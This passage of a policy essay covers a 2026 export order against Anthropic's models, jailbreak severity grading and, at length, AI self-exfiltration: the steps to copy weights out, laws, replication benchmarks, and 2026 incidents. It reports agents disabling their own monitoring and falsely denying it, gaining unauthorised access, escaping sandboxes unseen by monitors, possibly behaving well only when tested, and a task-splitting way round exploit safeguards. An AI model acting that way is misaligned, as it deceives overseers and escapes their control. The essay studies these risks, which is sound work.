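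Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised the matter with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its own AI models.

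Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. The administration reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Without published evidence, it is hard to rule out that the order was retaliation, though none of this proves that it was.

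### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which it privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for something. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

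Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two mismatches between the letter and the law it cites. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. It also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The bigger doubt is whether anything left the country. Export rules clearly cover sending a model's weights to Brazil. But if a programmer there types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and the programmer receives only text.

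To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needs the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute is over what counts as releasing. In 2016 the export control bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

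The government could answer that access does give the technology away, because of distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a computer runs, but the deemed export rule still excludes compiled programs. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make a compiled program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release.

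Congress seems to have shared the doubt. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought this necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered online software services. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, but applying it to them could shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

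Other laws fit no better. US sanctions law already reaches some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. Legion Legaltech, a customer that had lost access, raised this argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, called the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, but given the objections above, a court might well have rejected it.

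### Controlling answers instead of models

Rozenshtein suggests another way to apply export law, which comes much closer to a rule about an operation. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some software and equipment for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such software might therefore itself be controlled technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer.

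It doesn't justify the June order, which named two models but no particular output, and didn't identify the controlled items that the outputs would help to build. The order restricted access to answers that did not yet exist, and Harvard Law Review points out that potential access to answers is not a release of them either.

A government could still write a better order on this basis. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export law already covers outputs, because the law defines controlled information by its content, not by who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested models from four leading US developers using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Each model produced information in at least one category that probably counts as controlled defence data. Nobody built anything from the information to check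 whether it was correct.

Enforcing such a rule would be difficult, because export law is designed for cases where a known sender passes fixed information to a known recipient. Boeing, for example, knows which part it is shipping and to whom, but a model generates each answer on request, and the user may be anonymous. This difference raises four questions.

| Question | Answer for a shipped part | Answer for a model's output |
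|---|---|---|
| Who is the exporter? | The company that ships it | Probably the company that runs the model, even if a user tricks it |
| Is the information already public? | Someone can check before shipping | The model may combine public facts into something nobody has published |
| Who receives it? | A named buyer | An account holder who can lie about nationality and location |
| Is it controlled? | An expert can spend hours deciding | The provider would have to decide within seconds |

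The recipient matters because the same information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Civil liability is strict, so a company can break the law without intending to. Even if its classifier is good, each controlled answer the classifier misses could be a violation.

A Just Security article argues that providers have no good option under the present rules. They can't reliably classify every answer as they produce it, blocking every controlled field would make their models much less useful to engineers and students, and ignoring the rules risks penalties. The article proposes strict requirements for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, without expecting zero failures. It also recommends that regulators consider whether foreign models can produce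 the same information. Export law already lets officials relax controls on an item that is available abroad, a rule that closely resembles Anthropic's uplift test.

### An order limited to the operation

An order aimed at the danger the government described might have read as follows:

> Until further notice, Anthropic must obtain a licence before it lets any foreign person use Fable 5 to produce a working exploit, or to find a software vulnerability that other widely available models cannot find.

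Anthropic still couldn't have checked anyone's nationality, but it could have complied by blocking these two operations for everyone. Translators and most programmers would have kept access to the model. The order would have affected Mythos 5 much more because its partners had fewer safeguards, so officials would have had to license them one by one.

The wording also shows what the government would have had to prove. If Anthropic's tests are right, this order wouldn't cover the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, because weaker models can find them. It's less clear whether the order would cover the demonstration code, which might count as a working exploit even though Haiku 4.5 could write the same thing. Officials could limit the ban to exploits that other models can't produce, in which case nothing in the report would have violated it. Or they could ban all exploits, as Anthropic's own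 list does, but then even a demonstration of little practical use would be a violation.

They would also have to decide how much failure to tolerate. Anthropic argues that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every safeguard in use has some such weakness. An order requiring perfect blocking would therefore effectively ban the model. A workable order would have to specify an acceptable failure rate against a defined set of attacks and set a deadline for repairs when someone finds a new attack.

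CAISI is the most obvious body to test compliance. It would have to try to extract exploits from Fable 5, then give the same tasks to other widely available models to see whether Fable added anything. Anthropic made that comparison within about two weeks. CAISI could probably have repeated it, since it has run more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with several major developers. But it has only about 30 staff. It also reports to the commerce secretary, who signed the order, so a company might doubt its independence, and so might anyone worried that officials were being too lenient with a favoured company.

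Four members of the House, two from each party, asked for this kind of evidence while the models were still offline. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the dangerous capability was unique to one model, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. An order about an operation instead of a model would have had to state in its text what Anthropic must do to get it lifted.

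### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was, and nobody had an agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four things:

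- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors cannot lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix the problem soon.

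On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would probably get CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Sacks's "cyber weapon" would score much higher. The scale would not have settled this disagreement, but it would have reduced much of it to whether other available models can do the same, which a laboratory can test.

A company could still misuse the scale. Developers benefit from low scores and are helping to write the scoring rules. Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, developers can also use each weakly protected model to excuse the next one. To prevent this, an independent assessor would have to choose the comparison models and run the tests. No rating on the scale requires the government to respond in a particular way. Anthropic promises to begin emergency repairs immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but a CJS-0 rating would not legally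 have prevented the order of 12 June.

### Remedies between a patch and a shutdown

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes to fill that gap with a new agency and graduated remedies. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the agency could restrict access and require more logging. If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency could temporarily restrict that ability. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

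Under this scheme the government would have to prove its case. The agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, could then impose a temporary remedy, and would have to give the company a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review its orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. In June, Anthropic made a patch anyway, after 18 days in which nobody outside a small group could use either model.

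One objection is that nobody can review a frontier model in 72 hours. Rasser replies that the agency would only check one specific claim against tests it had already run before the model's release. That is reasonable for a claim like Amazon's, though checking a broad new attack could easily take longer. Another objection is that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June process was worse, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off a shutdown without independent checks or a public record. The proposed 30-day review before release would also burden companies that never cause trouble.

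The actual settlement contains no such ladder. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, but set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Kessler told Congress that the department had not needed other agencies to sign off on the June letter, and that companies now know the department has tools to limit the spread of models.

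This is hard to reconcile with an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly rejected mandatory licensing. Ten days later the administration took what Rasser calls "the most restrictive action in the history of American AI policy". A company that declines to volunteer now has to consider that the government might restrict its model too.

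Anthropic accepts government power in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Few parties to the dispute defend complete freedom to release models. The parties disagree mainly about what must be shown, and who must show it, before the government can stop a model.

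### What later versions of Fable may do

On 1 September Anthropic changed the rule. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. The distinction is imperfect because some people examine binaries for innocent reasons. But a classifier can detect which kind of file a user has supplied, which makes the rule much easier to enforce than one about the user's intentions. Fable 5.1 still may not build exploits.

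Anthropic's tests support treating finding flaws and exploiting them differently. In one test, models without safeguards searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and tried to exploit them. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, found flaws in 78.7 percent of trials, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4 percent. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of a program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another test, Mythos 5.1 exploited known flaws in part of the Firefox browser in 98 percent of trials, compared with 52 percent for Opus 5. Anyone may already use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, so stopping Fable 5.1 from doing so would have added little protection. The case for restricting exploitation is much stronger because Mythos 5.1 was far better at it than Opus 5.

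According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, the new safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives. Anthropic attributes this partly to the new permission to find vulnerabilities, so some of the improvement comes from a narrower rule rather than a more accurate classifier.

The remaining mistakes still affect programmers. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, which interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

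The restriction on exploits held up fairly well in outside tests that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions the testers did get one by splitting up the work, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps and Fable receiving only requests that its rules permit. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced similar results unaided, so these sessions may not show any extra danger, but they do show that dividing a task can get around this rule too.

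Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than 5.1 in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as strong as before. The model still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Organisations that need this work can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, the counterpart to the scheme for biologists.

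Business customers outside that programme can use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that letting users receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert, is much less risky than letting them instruct the model directly. The provider lists the few operations it permits, so it doesn't have to recognise every one it forbids. A patch can still help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. A customer could submit open-source code and use the resulting patch to attack people who are still running the unpatched version.

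## Self-exfiltration: an operation the model itself would perform

In the cases so far, a person asks a model for something and the provider decides whether to allow it. Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control, would not require a request. An agent, which is a model that runs commands and uses tools to finish long tasks, might do it while repairing a program overnight. A classifier that checks requests, like those that block pathogen protocols, would miss the copying because the request mentions only the repair. A rule against self-exfiltration therefore has to govern what the model does, and the developer has to enforce the rule on its own computers.

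News reports use "escape" for several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into someone else's system, breaking out of a restricted environment, escaping completely, and infiltrating an organisation from inside. By October 2026, AI agents had broken in and broken out, but complete escape and infiltration were still hypothetical. The difference matters because a developer can switch off an agent that has broken out as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, but can't switch off a copy running on a stranger's computer.

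### From the weights to a running copy

A model produces text, and other software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file. The model can't read its own weights just because it is running. To run a copy of itself elsewhere, it would have to complete four steps.

| Step | What the model would need | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Permission to open the files, or a flaw that gets around the permission | Strict permissions; approval by two people; keeping agents on separate machines |
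| Moving them out | A connection that can carry a very large file | Limits on outgoing data; a short list of permitted destinations |
| Obtaining computers | Money and an account, or control of someone else's machines | Cloud companies' identity checks; other people's security |
| Running a copy | Suitable chips, working software and time before anyone notices | Cloud companies' monitoring; the owners of the machines |

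The developer can block the first two steps with ordinary security, which it needs anyway against thieves and dishonest employees. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its model weights and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them.

The speed limit helps because the weights are large. If a model has P parameters of b bytes each and the connection carries r bits per second, sending the whole model takes t = 8Pb / r seconds. A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up a terabyte.

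| Outgoing limit | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Under the strictest of these limits, security staff would have three months to notice an exfiltration, though compression would shorten that time. A public chatbot would have to send out 200 gigabytes a day just to answer its users if it gave 100 million answers of two kilobytes each. The limit is therefore most useful on machines that store weights and have little reason to send anything out.

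A developer has much less influence over the last two steps. It can't make a cloud company in another country check customers' identities. The model's size helps here too, since a terabyte of weights would fill at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most people who own that many chips notice what runs on them.

Permissions are harder to apply to agents whose job involves the weights. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei regards this as ordinary business. But an agent that trains or installs models needs some access to their weights, so a developer that automates this work gives up part of its protection at the first step of self-exfiltration.

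In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, a coding agent with such access had a routine software maintenance task. The application and future instances of the agent ran on the same open-weight model. The agent retrained and replaced that model, although nobody had told it to train or install anything. The weights never left the machine, so this wasn't self-exfiltration, and a limit on outgoing data would have had no effect. A developer that wants to know which models it is running would presumably want to forbid such replacements too.

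### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists evading the control of its developer or user as one way a model could contribute to such an incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lost share value doesn't count as damage, so a collapse in the developer's own shares after an escape would not reach the threshold.

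The act does not forbid self-exfiltration, but it requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", and how it manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

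The reporting duty may not cover every case of self-exfiltration. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But exfiltration of weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a model copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing. The developer would have to report this only if the model had used deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model had copied itself through an unguarded connection without deceiving anyone, the incident might not qualify.

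The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the large-developer category. According to a California State Senate press release, the act creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it closely follows the California act. It uses the same general definition of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same provision on deceptive models. Exfiltration again counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The biggest difference for a developer is probably the reporting deadline,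 which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

An incident report in New York must state whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains, so people could not sue under it if an escaped model took over their computers.

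### The EU's code and the companies' own rules

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the only one of these texts to name self-exfiltration. A provider can sign the code to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most capable general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, which the code connects with self-replication, deception and resistance to being modified. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also protect unreleased weights against insiders, and the code counts the model itself as a possible insider. They must make a first report of any serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration, to the EU's AI Office within five days. This applies even if no one is hurt,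 so the silent copy on a rented server would be reportable under the code even if it were not under California law.

Company frameworks mostly treat self-exfiltration as a risk to study. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* placed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among its research categories, for which the company promised to develop tests but set no level of ability at which it would have to stop. Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version dropped that commitment, and a separate framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains nothing binding on models it uses internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. The lack of binding rules for internal models is the more serious criticism here, because the developer's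 own agents are the ones closest to the weights.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight.

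### Proposals for a red line

In *AI red lines* (2025), an article for the World Economic Forum, UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues propose prohibiting specific behaviours, such as self-replication and breaking into computer systems. They want each prohibition to be clear enough to measure, to cover something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere.

In *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024), Russell puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show before release that their systems won't cross the red line. Nobody can currently show this for a large language model. Russell accepts this because he wants to push developers towards systems whose behaviour they can predict. A developer would see the requirement as a de facto moratorium, and it would be hard to disagree.

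The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched at the United Nations with more than 200 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but leaves the choice of lines to them. One of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This goes further than a ban on the act of self-copying, because it would also cover a model that can copy itself but never does.

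| Text | Forbids the act? | Requires a risk assessment? | Requires a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes, from large developers | Within 15 days, if someone is hurt or the model deceived its developer |
| RAISE Act | No | Yes, from large developers | Within 72 hours, on similar conditions |
| EU code | No, but requires security against it | Yes | Within five days of a serious breach |
| Company frameworks | Generally not | Usually | Depends on the company |
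| Russell and colleagues | Yes | Developers would have to prove compliance | Not the main concern |
| Global Call | Would forbid the capability in one example | For governments to settle | For governments to settle |

### How much of it models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first broad test of these abilities, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, starting a copy on new computers and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true of nine groups. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last.

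By the end of 2025, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent to 60 percent in two years. These tests measure whether models can replicate when told to. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute had found no model trying to replicate spontaneously.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues gave a stronger demonstration by having agents break into vulnerable computers on a network and start working copies there. Each copy included the weights, the agent software and the instructions, and could repeat the process on another machine. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. Other models were tested copying Qwen's weights instead of their own. Claude Opus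 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, while from the previous generation Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent and GPT-5 in none.

These figures suggest that the last two steps are no longer much of an obstacle, at least for small models and poorly defended machines. They are almost no evidence about the first two steps for a closed model, because the experiment started with the weights available. Whether Claude or GPT could leave its developer's servers depends on security that no outsider has tested in public. Under the Global Call's example, though, Qwen3.6-27B would arguably already be illegal.

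### What agents did in 2026

Agents broke out of their intended limits several times in 2026, usually while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. On 16 July, the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

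Two later cases concern oversight more directly. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Published cases show that such behaviour happens but not how often, because a company can publish only what it notices. Noticing cases can be difficult. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set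 of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to break in anywhere. The rate could be far higher among the transcripts that did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent.

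Ordinary security caught at least one attempt of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that was given a misconfigured, impossible task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage. After the incident with Mythos 5, the institute paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had resumed most of its testing by October, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Much the same measures would obstruct self-exfiltration.

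### When the model suspects a test

Developers also test for such behaviour. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec's article on Mythos 5.2 gives the rates as 39 percent of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. Taking credentials that it shouldn't use is close to what a model would have to do to reach its own weights, so the twelvefold drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is good news.

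How good the lower rate is depends on why it dropped. The model may have learned to respect limits in general or only when someone seems to be checking, and either could produce a low rate in a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model's suspicion that nothing is real can also lead it to break rules. AISI tested this by replaying the scenario with Mythos 5 and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the rate of attacks did not fall. This weakens the explanation that the model thought it was playing a game, although it may not have believed what it was told.

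Clean test results could be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. If n independent tests produce no breach, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 0.05. Ten thousand clean tests would put the rate below 0.03 percent, which still allows 300 breaches a day for a company whose agents perform a million tasks a day. If the model considers whether it is in a test in 96 percent of the runs, and those runs reveal nothing about its behaviour elsewhere, only 400 informative tests remain. The limit then rises to 0.75 percent, or 7,500 breaches a day. This is the worst case, since a model that wonders whether it is being tested may behave as it would otherwise.

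The 96 percent figure comes from one of the tests of Mythos 5.2 that AISI ran before the model's release, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December study. In that study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

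Developers commonly have one model monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often the reasoning the agent writes while planning them. That reasoning is useful to the monitor only if the agent needs to write it. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model managed problems of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when told to, though they can't keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study did not measure how often they do this without being told to.

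In another experiment, researchers told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

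The 45 percent and Anthropic's 3.1 percent are compatible because they measure different things. AISI tested whether a pre-release version without safeguards could get out when told to, and Anthropic tested whether the model overstepped its limits when nobody had told it to. If the model suspected it was being tested, it might have held back in AISI's test and behaved better than usual in Anthropic's, in which case the figures would understate both its ability and the danger.

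AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the OpenAI cases where agents tried to alter their own logs or weaken monitoring, their written reasoning stayed transparent. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is the kind of risk assessment that the new laws rely on. Its claims about misaligned models vary in strength. It considers Anthropic's models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but catastrophic harm from an unknown and pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It lists weight security and sandboxing among the measures that would block harm. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026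 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, points out that the overall rating of the risk from misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They attributed little of this to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

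This is an uncomfortable basis for a low rating, because the models' abilities keep growing. The review is also limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto its publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers ran no tests of their own, so if models recognised Anthropic's tests and this distorted the results, the distortion carried over into the review.

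### For and against a bright line

Self-exfiltration is easier to forbid than the operations a general model performs for its users. No vaccine researcher or journalist needs a model to copy itself out of a data centre without authorisation, so a ban would not need a safety margin or verified access. A ban would also largely avoid Mowshowitz's worry about surveillance, because the developer would monitor its own agents and network instead of its customers' conversations. The developer would not have to judge anyone's intentions either, because it could keep a list of approved copies and treat any other copy as a breach.

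The line is a little less clear than this suggests. Developers copy models constantly and increasingly have agents do it, so the ban has to cover only copying without permission. OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and an agent could similarly take an instruction to back up a server as permission to copy itself. Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as the same model, because an agent might train a smaller model on its own answers and send that out instead. These are ordinary drafting problems, and requiring explicit approval for each copy would solve most of them.

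Enforcement is harder because the only witness to a breach may be the developer, which has a strong incentive to keep quiet and may not even notice. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had had a gap for eleven months. A regulator can't rely on tests instead, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks and little else. Cotra therefore thinks that people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them.

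A penalty also comes too late, because the developer pays it after the weights have gone, and paying doesn't bring them back. The model itself loses nothing from a fine. Large penalties could still make developers spend more on security beforehand, but a company that thinks a breach is very unlikely, and that nobody else would know about it, will heavily discount even a large penalty. Under SB 53, the penalty for failing to report a reportable breach would be at most $1 million.

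These objections count against a rule that only bans self-exfiltration and fines violations, but much less against a rule on the first two steps. Such a rule could require a developer to keep agents away from the weights unless a person approves each access, and to limit how fast data can leave. An inspector could check the limit by trying to send out a dummy file as large as the model. No model would take part in this test, so the result would not depend on whether a model suspected it was being tested. The EU code's security commitments come closest to such a rule, while SB 53 lets each developer decide what security to describe and then holds the developer to that description.

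Such an inspection would miss a model that ran unauthorised copies of itself on the developer's own computers, because it would need neither an outgoing connection nor a rented machine. METR has begun to assess this danger, which it calls rogue deployment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that examined the risks from agents they use internally, though no law required them to.

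## Models that run on the user's own computer

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as developers of open-weight models do, users can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. They can also reverse its refusal training with some further training (fine-tuning). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo even the methods designed to resist tampering.

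The largest open models are too big for a home computer, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could run classifiers. But users can switch to a host without them, or rent chips and run the model themselves. Smaller models are also improving quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

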